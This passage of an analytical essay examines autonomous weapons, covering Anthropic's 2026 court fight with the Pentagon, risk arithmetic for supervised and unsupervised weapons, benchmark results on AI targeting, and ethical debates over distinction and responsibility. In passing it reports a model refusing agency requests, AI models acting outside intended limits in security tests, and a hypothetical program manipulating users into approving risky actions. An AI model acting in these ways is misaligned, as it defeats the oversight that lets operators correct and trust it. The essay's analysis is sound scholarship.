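| Court | What Anthropic challenged | Rulings in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal district court in San Francisco | Trump's order, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under one law | Suspended the measures on 26 March and found them unlawful on 27 August |
| Federal appeals court in Washington | The designation under the other law | Refused to suspend it on 8 April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September |

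Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the company's right to free speech. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, but the record did not support treating Anthropic as a saboteur. The government seemed likely to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

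The appeals court majority in Washington found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. In a passage quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), it cited the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. That worry applies better to limits built into a model than to the two limits in Anthropic's contract, because training can make a model refuse requests but a contract clause cannot shut it down. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the CDC, the American public health agency, though the military used a separate version.

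At the hearing in May, two of the judges called Claude unpredictable and a "black box", while the third called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If Claude is unpredictable, that is also a reason to keep it out of autonomous weapons, as Anthropic wanted. The government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its unpredictability is not a reason to prefer another supplier.

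On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case* summary. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Unless the court agrees, the designation in this case remains in force. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon would not have to buy Claude again. A government lawyer had said the Pentagon meant to finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*.

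### Was Anthropic's objection to autonomy or to reliability?

The company's objection to use in weapons was mainly about reliability. In a statement quoted by Built In, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe today's leading models were "reliable enough to be used in fully autonomous weapons", and that using them this way would endanger American troops and civilians. A sufficiently reliable model would remove that objection, but the company would still have reason to limit surveillance, because it defended that limit as a matter of fundamental rights.

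Reliability was not the only concern. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei discussed autonomous weapons and surveillance together as technologies that democracies might abuse, and called for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". A government could still turn a perfectly accurate weapon on its own citizens, and the accuracy might make the weapon more useful for that purpose. This concern is about who controls the weapons, and it differs from the belief that no machine should ever decide to kill, however well it does so and whoever commands it.

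In its main argument, Anthropic followed the order that Zheng and colleagues recommend, first judging what Claude could do reliably and then limiting what users could let it do. The Pentagon objected mainly to a supplier setting that limit. Its directive on autonomy in weapons also requires testing and senior approval, but the Pentagon wrote that directive and can change it.

Hegseth had tried to settle the matter for all suppliers on 9 January with a memorandum that required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. A supplier that accepts the clause lets the military decide how to use its model within the law. Since American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, the clause by itself does not rule them out. Hegseth told Anthropic that its competitors had never raised the same concerns.

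OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon just as Anthropic's talks collapsed. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. Because OpenAI is a rival, his opinion is weak evidence of how well the layer works. If the layer is a technical safeguard, it could restrain the model even when a user tried to break the rules, which Anthropic's contract could not do. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, though not on their employers' behalf.

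### What restraint depends on

A limit on what a system may do restrains it only if the system obeys the limit or cannot exceed it. Anthropic's contract bound the Pentagon but had no effect on Claude. Training a model to refuse certain requests, or instructing it to wait for approval, affects the model directly but works only if the model behaves as intended. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that AI models from several companies, including some of its own, acted outside their intended limits during security tests in 2026.

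Physical limits do not depend on how the model behaves. A program with no connection to a firing circuit cannot fire, however capable it is. But a physical limit is hard to lift in an emergency. If a crew had to connect a cable before its defences could respond to a missile, the missile might arrive first. Armed forces may therefore prefer a software setting, which they can change in seconds, although a fault, an intruder or the program itself might also change it.

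A capable program can also influence an attack without being connected to the weapon. Feng and colleagues ask how developers could detect a program that has aims in conflict with its user's and gradually persuades an inattentive user to approve risky actions. In the valley, the program might be unable to fire, but the officer would still be choosing from the vehicles it had selected to report.

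## How do intelligence and autonomy each change the risk of a wrong attack?

More intelligence usually makes a weapon less likely to attack the wrong target, while more autonomy usually lets it do more damage before someone stops it. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) defines risk as the probability of a failure combined with its consequences, so both effects change the risk. It defines a failure as any behaviour the operator did not intend, so a weapon can fail even when its software does exactly what the programmers wrote.

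The consequences of a wrong attack depend on damage potential, the harm a failing system could do before a person can correct it. According to Scharre, damage potential is higher if the weapon has a more hazardous task, attacks faster, carries more ammunition, can travel further, or takes people longer to stop. A bomber carrying 18 tonnes of bombs could do far more damage than a small drone with a pistol, even if both choose their targets equally badly.

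The time people need to stop a faulty weapon depends mainly on its autonomy, not on how well it chooses targets. An operator who must approve each attack can halt the weapon after a single one. A supervisor of a weapon that attacks without approval must first notice the fault, work out what to do and then do it. Scharre compares the supervisor of a very fast weapon to an inattentive driver in a self-driving car on a busy motorway, for whom a steering wheel provides only "the illusion of control".

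### Four weapons with the same sensor

Scharre illustrates this with four weapons that attack radars. The HARM missile and the Harpy exist. The other two are hypothetical drones that search a wide area, carry several missiles and return to base. One sends each target to a person for approval, and the other attacks without approval. All four could use the same sensor and program, so they could be equally intelligent. Suppose the program starts to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

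| Weapon | Where it might find a wrong target | Wrong attacks before someone can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | A small area, for a few minutes | One, after which the pilot can stop firing HARMs |
| Harpy | A wide area, for more than two and a half hours | One for each Harpy already in the air |
| Drone that waits for approval | A wide area, but it attacks only what a person approves | One, after which the person can refuse the next |
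| Drone that attacks alone | A wide area, possibly for 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

A HARM and a Harpy can each hit only one wrong target, but the Harpy is more likely to do so because it searches a larger area for longer. Autonomy therefore affects the probability of a wrong attack as well as the damage it does. The Harpy's operators also do not know which radar it will hit, so unlike a HARM's pilot, they cannot consider whether that radar is in a city.

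The drone that attacks alone could start a war that nobody had decided to fight, and a better recognition program would not prevent that. Because the drone can return to base, commanders might send it on patrol during a crisis, which they could not do with a Harpy. It might then correctly recognise an enemy radar and destroy it.

### A weapon with twelve munitions

An invented example shows how intelligence and autonomy combine. A weapon carries 12 munitions and fires one every 30 seconds. On some missions its program fails and misidentifies every target. If an officer must approve each shot, and misses the first mistake but notices the result and refuses the next shot, the weapon makes one wrong attack. If a supervisor needs two minutes to stop the weapon, it makes four wrong attacks, at 0, 30, 60 and 90 seconds. Without supervision, it makes 12.

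| Supervision | Wrong attacks if the program fails | Expected per mission, cruder program (fails on 10% of missions) | Expected per mission, better program (fails on 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer approves each shot | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| A supervisor needs two minutes to stop it | 4 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| None | 12 | 1.2 | 0.12 |

The better program reduces the expected number of wrong attacks to a tenth at every level of supervision. Adding an approval step to an unsupervised weapon reduces it to a twelfth with either program. The better program without supervision is therefore expected to make slightly more wrong attacks (0.12) than the cruder one with an approval step (0.1), but fewer than the cruder one under the slow supervisor (0.4). The unsupervised weapon would have to fail on no more than one mission in 120 to match the cruder program with an approval step.

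The averages also don't show how the wrong attacks are grouped. Over 1,000 missions, the cruder program with an approval step would make about 100 wrong attacks, one at a time. The better program without supervision would make about 120, in ten bursts of 12 that each last five and a half minutes. A government trying to avoid a war might fear the bursts much more than the single attacks.

The example assumes that a failure lasts for the whole mission, as it might if the program's training data didn't include the local type of lorry. If the mistakes were isolated and random, stopping after the first would achieve little, because the next shot would probably be correct. An approval step would then help only if the officer could spot a wrong target before approving it.

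### One flaw in a hundred weapons

If an army had 100 copies of the unsupervised weapon and all of them failed at once, they could make 1,200 wrong attacks in five and a half minutes.

With the better program, an operation using all 100 weapons has an expected total of 12 wrong attacks, whether the weapons fail separately or together. If they fail separately, about one weapon fails per operation. If they always fail together, 99 operations in 100 have no wrong attacks, and the other has 1,200.

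Scharre considers shared flaws a key difference between machines and people. One soldier's mistake can kill many people, but thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way, as copies of a program easily can. When eight American F-22 fighters crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computers failed because of a software flaw that testers had missed. In a war, the enemy would also look for such flaws, since a trick that fools one weapon should fool every copy.

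An approval step would limit the 100 weapons to about 100 wrong attacks, or fewer if the first officer to notice the flaw warned the others, though the flaw itself would remain. Scharre compares this step to the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices fall too quickly.

Fixing a flaw in software can affect as many decisions as the flaw did. In 2025, the US Air Force tested attack-planning software in an experiment called DASH-2. In one case, one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent, according to Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy*. Two suppliers' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour. For every 6,000 solutions, a rise from 70 to 90 per cent would mean 1,200 fewer invalid ones.

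### How reliable is AI target recognition?

Armed forces rarely publish the failure rates of their weapons, but researchers have tested similar software. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of image-recognition program on 3,316 video frames from a French military site and a Norwegian test area. The programs had been trained on civilian pictures, not on any of this footage. They only had to find people and vehicles, without distinguishing a tank from a car.

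The best program scored close to 30 per cent average precision, out of a possible 100. Missing objects or reporting ones that are not there lowers this score. Larger versions generally did better, but all had difficulty with small objects seen from the air, which a drone would often have to recognise.

Programs trained on military pictures should do better, and Liezenga and colleagues conclude that such training is still crucial. But an enemy can change what its vehicles look like. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors trained on 360 pictures of uncamouflaged military vehicles. The detectors did substantially worse on 303 pictures of camouflaged vehicles, even though most of these vehicles were close and clearly visible. The main difficulty was telling similar types apart.

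Stein and colleagues then made the detector more intelligent, but no more autonomous, by using AI image editors to add artificial camouflage to the training pictures. Average precision rose by 20.1 points for vehicles covered in foliage and 14.4 points for those under netting, but only 4.4 points for those with multi-spectral camouflage, which is meant to defeat several kinds of sensor.

Such gains do not always carry over to new places. *SULAND v2* (2026) tested programs that find landmines lying on the ground and found that their ranking changed in unfamiliar surroundings. Larger programs did not consistently keep more of their accuracy than smaller ones. The program that scores best on an army's home range may therefore not be the best one for a war elsewhere.

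### How reliable are AI models in military decisions?

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine language models plan military action, using 136 written scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, recommended a lawful action in 92 per cent of the situations where the law limited its options. The worst, a small model that can run on a laptop, did so in 31 per cent.

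Greater intelligence also changed the kind of mistakes the models made, as well as how often they made them. Small models frequently authorised strikes on hospitals or civilian areas, with no sign that they had recognised the legal protection. The leading commercial models tended to make subtler mistakes, such as misjudging whether the expected harm to civilians was proportionate, which a hurried officer may find harder to spot. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), another set of tests based on military doctrine, reports a similar pattern. Models were better at picking out facts, such as signs of hostile intent, than at weighing proportionality when the facts were uncertain.

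Contradictory information worsened the models' plans more than missing information did. Li and colleagues scored each plan's quality from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.84 with the full scenario, 0.74 when they deleted 40 per cent of the information, and 0.48 when they replaced the same share with conflicting reports. The models tended to follow one version of events and ignore the contradiction instead of becoming more cautious. An enemy could therefore plant false reports to make a system fail much more often than it did in tests with clean data.

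These percentages are not error rates to expect in a war. Li and colleagues deliberately included difficult legal dilemmas. They also used three of the nine AI models they tested as judges. The judges followed checklists written by military lawyers, and AI models using the checklists agreed with human experts on about 89 per cent of a 27-scenario sample. The tests date from early 2026, and the leading companies have released stronger models since.

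Longer missions may also raise the risk of a wrong attack. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), researchers ran three publicly available models through simulated conflicts. All three proposed some civilian targets, and the rate rose as the simulations went on. If weapons behaved the same way, a longer unsupervised mission would allow more time for mistakes, and later attacks would be more likely to be mistakes.

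Human planners and software both make mistakes. In DASH-2, software produced ten attack plans in about eight seconds, while staff took 16 minutes to produce three. A US general said that some of the software's plans would not work and that its errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

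The software did much better in the next experiment, DASH-3. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97 per cent of the plans from the best tool, out of those built by seven teams, were viable, compared with 48 per cent of the human planners' plans. Those figures come from the Air Force's own simulation, and people had to add the effects of weather by hand. Even so, a commander who insisted on human-written plans for safety might get worse ones.

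### Why a more capable weapon can be harder to predict

A sophisticated machine can surprise its owner, as Scharre's thermostat did. One reason is that longer programs contain more errors. Rigorous testing can reduce these to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at those rates it would contain between 2,000 and 10,000 errors. Many may never matter, but testers cannot try every combination of circumstances in which one might.

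Complexity can also lengthen the time people need to intervene. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, operators took eight minutes to discover that one vital valve was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. Suppose the better program in the twelve-munition example were so hard to understand that its supervisor needed four minutes to intervene instead of two. Each failure would then cause eight wrong attacks instead of four. The program's expected wrong attacks per mission would rise from 0.04 to 0.08, which is still below the cruder program's 0.4, but the delay would halve the benefit of supervision.

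The people responsible for a system may also be wrong about how often it fails. After the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight as high as about 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, fewer than 100 missions later.

A weapon with a low failure rate can still make many wrong attacks if it has enough opportunities to fail. The Defense Science Board estimated that American Patriot air-defence batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, two million encounters would produce 200 wrong attacks.

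### When the operator makes the mistake

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq War, and their operators contributed both times. On 24 March, a battery mistook a British Tornado for a radar-hunting missile. Its operator trusted the machine too much and approved the shot, which killed the crew.

On 2 April, a Patriot missile hit an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Scharre, the system had detected a missile that did not exist, and the operator switched the battery to "ready" without realising or remembering that it would then fire by itself. Lewis (2018) writes instead, in *AI and Autonomy in War*, that the system mistook the aircraft for a missile and the operator approved the attack despite having information to the contrary.

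Two of the Patriots' 11 engagements in the war were against these aircraft. Scharre argues that a fully autonomous version could have shot down many more, because nobody could have stopped it. However, the Patriots' operators did not solve the problem as quickly as the officer in the twelve-munition example. The day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it.

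Operators can also block correct attacks. Suppose the officer in the example wrongly rejects 5 per cent of correctly identified targets. With the better program, the approval step would prevent an average of 0.11 wrong attacks per mission but block about 0.6 correct ones. The blocked attacks may matter little if the targets are parked military lorries, but if they are missiles heading for a ship, the approval step could make the crew less safe.

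Lewis notes that human mistakes have killed civilians in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and Yemen, and argues that in some settings machines are no riskier than people. He also describes how the international force in Afghanistan reduced the civilian deaths it caused. Its commanders planned operations more carefully, for example by positioning snipers beforehand so that troops would need less artillery. Soldiers then had fewer decisions to make under pressure. Such planning can make a wrong attack less likely whether a person or a machine fires.

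People can also catch mistakes that a weapon cannot detect. In April 1999, an American aircrew was steering a weapon towards coordinates in Serbia where headquarters expected a radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. They steered the weapon into an empty field. The weapon had been working properly, but someone had apparently sent it to the wrong place.

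C-RAM, a system that protects American bases from rockets and mortar shells, relies on both a computer and a human operator to prevent wrong attacks. The computer sets a no-fire zone around friendly aircraft, which it can track more reliably than people can, and the operator verifies each target before the system fires. Suppose one in 100 of the computer's proposed targets were wrong and the operator missed one in ten of those mistakes. One proposal in 1,000 would then lead to a wrong attack. If the operator approved every proposal, the rate would be one in 100.

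## Which objections to autonomous weapons would better machines answer?

More accurate machines would answer some objections to autonomous weapons but strengthen others. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, groups the main ethical objections into those about whether the weapons would work properly, whether anyone would be accountable for them, and whether killing by machine violates human dignity. An objection concerns too little intelligence if it would disappear once the machine chose its targets extremely well, and too much autonomy if it would disappear once a person had to approve every attack.

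| Objection | Would a machine that chose better answer it? | Would human approval of each attack answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon cannot tell civilians from combatants | Mostly | Only if the person can tell them apart |
| It cannot judge whether civilian harm is excessive | Partly | Yes, if the person has enough time and information |
| Nobody is responsible for what it does | No, and it could make the problem worse | Mostly |
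| A machine should not decide to kill a person | No | Yes, if the person really decides |
| It makes war easier to start | No, and it could make the problem worse | No |

The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller rejects most of these objections but finds the last one the most persuasive. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he explains that leaders may go to war more readily if they can send machines instead of soldiers, and even more readily if the machines spare civilians. Requiring a person to approve each shot would not help, because a remotely piloted drone also keeps soldiers out of danger. Heller adds that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect.

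### Telling civilians from combatants

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made an influential case that machines could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he points out that a robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It can carry sensors that people lack, combine information from many sources quickly, and act without fear or anger. It also need not share the human tendency to fit new information to existing beliefs, which may have contributed to an American warship shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots working alongside soldiers could also record and report crimes.

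Arkin's evidence about soldiers includes a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10 per cent reported mistreating civilians, by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Seventeen per cent agreed that troops should treat all civilians as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian. The survey shows that soldiers' conduct could be much better, but not that robots would do better, and Arkin had tested his own prototype only in simulation.

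In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Ronald Arkin expected robots to outperform soldiers "not soon and not easily", and only in narrow situations alongside human troops. He supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons until they met international standards. But he thought there might be a moral duty to use them if they turned out to save civilian lives.

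Most of Arkin's reasons favour making machines more intelligent, not more autonomous. Better sensors and faster analysis would also help an officer who still approved every shot. An officer controlling a robot from a safe distance would not need to shoot in self-defence. Only two of the advantages require the machine to act alone: it can respond faster than a person, and it keeps an angry or biased person out of the final decision. Arkin notes that drones have been misused even with a human operator directly in charge.

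Recognition is hardest when fighters wear no uniform. Roff (2015), in *Autonomous weapons*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "'combatant' is not a visual category". A farmer who carries a rifle for protection may look just like an insurgent. Heller replies that the law usually depends on what people visibly wear or do. Soldiers wear uniforms, people who surrender lay down their weapons and raise their hands, and civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, for example by shooting. He thinks machines can learn to recognise all these signs.

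Heller concedes that a human soldier would understand one kind of scene better than a machine. In his example, based on one from Human Rights Watch, two children are playing with realistic toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother is running after them, but her words do not reveal that it is a game. AI has improved greatly since Heller wrote this, so the example may not stay difficult for long.

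The military ethicist Nathan Wood suggests a cautious rule for wars in which some fighters wear no uniform in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Texas National Security Review, 2026). The weapon would treat everyone without a uniform as a civilian until it had conclusive evidence that they were taking part in the fighting. It would fail to recognize many lookouts and people who direct mortar fire by phone, but human soldiers often fail to recognize them too.

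### Judging proportionality

A weapon that recognised every target correctly could still break the rule of proportionality by misjudging the harm to civilians, the military advantage or the balance between them. According to Heller, methods for estimating civilian harm already exist, and engineers could program them into a weapon.

Military advantage is harder to estimate because it depends on the wider battle. Suppose a weapon recognises a bridge with six civilians on it. Destroying the bridge may be very valuable on the morning that enemy tanks are due to cross it, and almost worthless the next day, although the bridge looks the same. A weapon might be better at telling the difference if it could understand the commander's plans, but better cameras would not help. Even so, the leading language models were weak on proportionality in Li and colleagues' tests.

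The philosopher Peter Asaro thinks deciding what is excessive is a different kind of task. In a passage Heller quotes from *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), he argues that the value of a military objective and the value of the lives at risk are not fixed, and that people partly set them when they judge. If he is right, there would be no correct answer for a more intelligent machine to find. The objection would then concern autonomy, because it would be about who may decide how many lives a military objective is worth.

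However, some answers are clearly wrong. No reasonable commander would kill 200 civilians to destroy one lorry, and a machine could learn to avoid attacks like that. Asaro's point is stronger among the answers that reasonable commanders would accept. A person can also make the judgement before launch by deciding how much civilian harm the whole attack may cause.

### Does the weapon itself have to distinguish?

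Wood argues that critics misread the principle of distinction. The law places the duty on the people who attack, not on their equipment. Rifles and bombs cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, but soldiers may use these weapons if they direct them at military targets and take the required precautions. The legal question is therefore where, when and with what limits a commander may use a particular autonomous weapon.

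Wood imagines an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians among the soldiers inside. The target is important enough that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small autonomous drone would kill all the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. He argues that the attacker must use the drone, since the law requires attackers to minimise civilian harm.

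A critic might object that the bomb kills civilians incidentally, while the drone picks them out and shoots them. Wood replies that the commander directs both weapons at the command centre. The drone does not attack anyone in the legal sense, because it only executes a process that a person started.

Wood's reply is convincing for a drone confined to one building, where the commander knows what the target is and roughly who is inside. It is less convincing for a drone that searches a whole city for a day, because the law also forbids attacks not directed at a specific military objective. Sari's view that attackers must verify the actual person or object under attack would also make Wood's position harder to defend.

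The attacker may also have options besides the bomb and the autonomous drone, such as a drone with a video link that lets an operator approve each shot. If the operator recognised the mops, fewer civilians would die. The duty to minimise harm would then favour the supervised drone over the autonomous one, as long as the link was feasible and did not cause the attack to fail.

Wood's argument also makes this objection harder to classify as one about intelligence, because commanders can answer it without improving the weapon's recognition. They can restrict a weapon with poor recognition to places where its mistakes do little harm.

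### Who is responsible?

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine knows that they want to surrender and kills them anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow argues that here there is nobody to try:

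1. An army can fight justly only if someone can be responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the army about the risk, or if the machine has learned to make choices they could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares them to the parents of children who have left home.
3. The commanding officer is responsible for a shell that lands off target. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders do not determine what it does, and blaming the officer is unfair.
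4. The machine is not responsible, because responsibility requires that punishment be possible, and a machine that cannot suffer cannot be punished.
5. Since nobody can be responsible, using the weapon is unethical.

The second and third steps apply only to very capable machines. Sparrow accepts that existing weapons that simply pursue a target raise no new ethical questions. His argument is about a machine that acts for reasons of its own and revises its beliefs and values through experience. He calls such a machine "autonomous" in a sense close to the philosophical one, so his argument concerns what the machine is like as well as its freedom to fire. He compares it to a child soldier, who is capable enough to make choices that commanders do not control, but not mature enough to be held responsible for them.

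Greater intelligence therefore makes Sparrow's objection stronger. The objection would disappear only if machines became full moral persons who could suffer punishment. An army that sent them to war would then be risking the lives of persons, which is what it had built machines to avoid. In security tests in 2026, AI models acted outside their intended limits, so choices that programmers did not intend are less hypothetical than in 2007. But on Sparrow's account, unpredictability alone does not clear the officer of blame.

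Sparrow makes a simpler complaint about landmines, which is that nobody takes responsibility for deciding who dies. This complaint applies even to weapons with no intelligence. Having a person approve each attack would answer it, and Sparrow thinks this would also avoid the larger problem for a while. But some of that problem can remain even when a person makes the final decision. He asks whether a pilot is fully responsible for shooting down an aircraft that an AI has wrongly labelled as hostile.

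Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, replies that armies already have a way to assign blame. Soldiers do not fight purely for their own ends, and their commanders share responsibility for what they do. His example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq. Green and others from his platoon raped and murdered a 14-year-old girl, and Green also killed her parents and sister. Schieman blames Green's superiors as well as Green, because the army kept him on duty after he told an army stress team that he had no interests "other than killing Iraqis".

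Schieman argues that commanders must know what a machine cannot do and restrict it accordingly. The US Navy's Captor mine released a homing torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. It could not detect whether the two countries were at war, so commanders were responsible for when and where they used it. Schieman recommends giving machines less freedom than their abilities would allow, as societies do with teenagers. The Navy's Aegis system, for example, can defend ships entirely by itself, but crews generally use that mode only as a last resort.

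This reply works best when commanders had some warning, as Green's did. Suppose instead that a weapon passes 10,000 tests, including many with surrendering soldiers, and then bombs men with their hands raised. Additional Protocol I makes commanders liable for a subordinate's crimes if they knew the crimes were going to happen, or had information from which they should have known. The weapon's commander had no such information. Schieman writes "so much the worse for fairness", accepting that command can be unfair.

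Sparrow had considered blaming the commander anyway, but he thought this would be unfair and regarded the unfairness as a reason not to use the weapon. He and Schieman still disagree about whether someone who knowingly takes a small risk deserves the blame if harm results. Schieman has the better case if the commander could have chosen a safer weapon, because the commander controlled that choice.

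### Should a machine decide to kill?

Asaro argues that people have a moral and legal duty not to delegate the authority to kill to unsupervised machines. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, wrote that a machine "cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision" to use force, even if it is more accurate than a person. He thought a human should make a new decision each time. Human Rights Watch objects that the algorithms "reduce people to data points". The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) reports that some governments have made similar arguments at the CCW.

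This objection concerns autonomy, because it would remain even if the machine never made a mistake. Greater intelligence can strengthen it. Horowitz gives the example of the Harpy, whose operators must make sure before launch that there is a lawful radar for it to attack. A more capable weapon could check for itself whether the radar was on the roof of a hospital. Such a weapon would probably kill fewer patients, but a machine would be making a judgement that a person used to make. Asaro would rather have engineers use technology to help people make more ethical decisions, which would add intelligence without adding autonomy.

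Heller replies that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who perceives clearly, reasons calmly and reflects on the value of a life before taking it. In a real firefight, most soldiers just want to survive. The crew of a bomber at 25,000 feet never see the people they kill. In "signature strikes", American drone operators have attacked groups of unidentified men who seemed to behave like terrorists. Heller also denies that autonomous weapons decide anything, since they carry out targeting rules that people have chosen.

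These examples show that autonomous weapons are not uniquely undignified, but a critic can condemn signature strikes too. Evidence that soldiers are biased or frightened matters less to the dignity objection than to the one about distinction, because Heyns asked that a person make the decision, and a flawed person can still do that. Heller accepts that nobody can refute a pure objection of this kind, because people either accept its premises or they don't.

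*Crimes of Dispassion*, a reply to the defenders of autonomous weapons, argues that they idealise too, and that using machines to kill erodes the users' moral restraint. Sparrow returned to the subject in *Robots and Respect* (2016), concluding that the case for calling these weapons evil in themselves is weaker than some critics had claimed, but still strong enough to support a ban.

### From "it would choose better" to "it should be free to choose"

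Even if a machine chooses targets better than soldiers do, that is not enough reason for armies to let it choose, because skill alone does not give anyone permission to act. A hospital, for example, checks even a brilliant surgeon's qualifications, establishes who will answer for any mistakes, and asks for the patient's consent. Heller, however, argues that if autonomous weapons could reduce civilian deaths, the law would require states to use them.

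Comparing machines with soldiers working alone may also be the wrong test, because a machine that outperforms them may still do worse than a soldier and a machine working together, as the C-RAM example suggested.

Before letting a machine choose targets, an army would have to verify that it chooses better than soldiers do in the place where it will fight and against an enemy trying to fool it. Showing that mistakes are rare takes many tests. If a weapon passes *n* independent tests without a wrong attack, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 tests without a wrong attack, and the result would apply only to similar conditions. They would also need to know how often soldiers make the same mistake. Heller admits that there is no obvious way to compare how well people and machines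 recognise a faked surrender.

A defender of autonomous weapons can reply by proposing narrower missions. Wood argues that a weapon only has to be predictable enough for a particular mission, and Arkin wants armies to introduce these weapons gradually. These are sensible answers, but they only justify allowing the weapons to perform specific tasks, not giving them a general freedom to choose.

The inference also assumes that someone will answer for the mistakes that remain. A defender can propose making the commander who launches the weapon liable for what it does. Horowitz expects this would encourage commanders to use only weapons they trust, though he doubts it would be fair if the weapon malfunctioned through no fault of theirs. Arkin would also hold scientists, manufacturers and policymakers accountable if they broke the law. Governments could adopt such rules without improving any machine.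 But the rules must work in practice, and Horowitz notes that nobody was held personally accountable for the malfunction when a Patriot battery shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

Finally, the defender must show that letting a machine choose its targets wrongs nobody, or that the benefits outweigh the wrong. Heller and Wood argue the first, saying that people make the real decision when they set the rules and launch the weapon. This is plausible for a weapon with a simple rule, such as the Harpy. It is harder to maintain if the reason for giving the machine autonomy is that its judgement is better than a soldier's.

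The other option is to point to the lives saved. Heller cites the philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who think that reducing civilian deaths in a war from 10,000 to 1,000 might well justify using a machine that cannot act for moral reasons. Sparrow also accepts that fewer civilian deaths would be a strong argument for these weapons. This answer will not persuade someone who thinks that no number of lives saved could justify letting a machine decide to kill. A defender could still offer to limit the weapons to targets such as missiles and unoccupied vehicles.

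All these assumptions are easier to defend for Phalanx than for a drone that hunts individual fighters in a city, although the drone would need to be far more intelligent. Phalanx has a narrow task that engineers can test, a crew that switches it on and can be held responsible for its use, and targets that are usually missiles.

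## Does human approval still restrain a system that outpaces its operator?

An approval step restrains a weapon only if the person approving would sometimes refuse. Suppose a program proposes 300 targets a day and an officer approves every one after a glance. The program has no autonomy in engaging targets, since nothing fires without the officer's approval. But the army attacks the same targets it would have attacked without the approval step.

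The program in this example has little formal autonomy (permission to act without approval) but a great deal of effective autonomy (freedom from any check that could change the result). A critic could argue that this gap grows with the program's ability. A more capable program makes more and better proposals, so its supervisor has less time and less reason to check each one. Intelligence would then produce effective autonomy regardless of the rules, and a law requiring a human signature would restrain very little.

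### Why people accept what a machine proposes

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines automation bias as relying on an AI aid more than its reliability justifies. The definition refers to reliability because a better machine's output needs less checking. Automation bias leads to errors of commission, as when an officer approves a strike on a bus because the program labelled it a rocket launcher, and errors of omission, as when an officer overlooks a real launcher because the program raised no alert.

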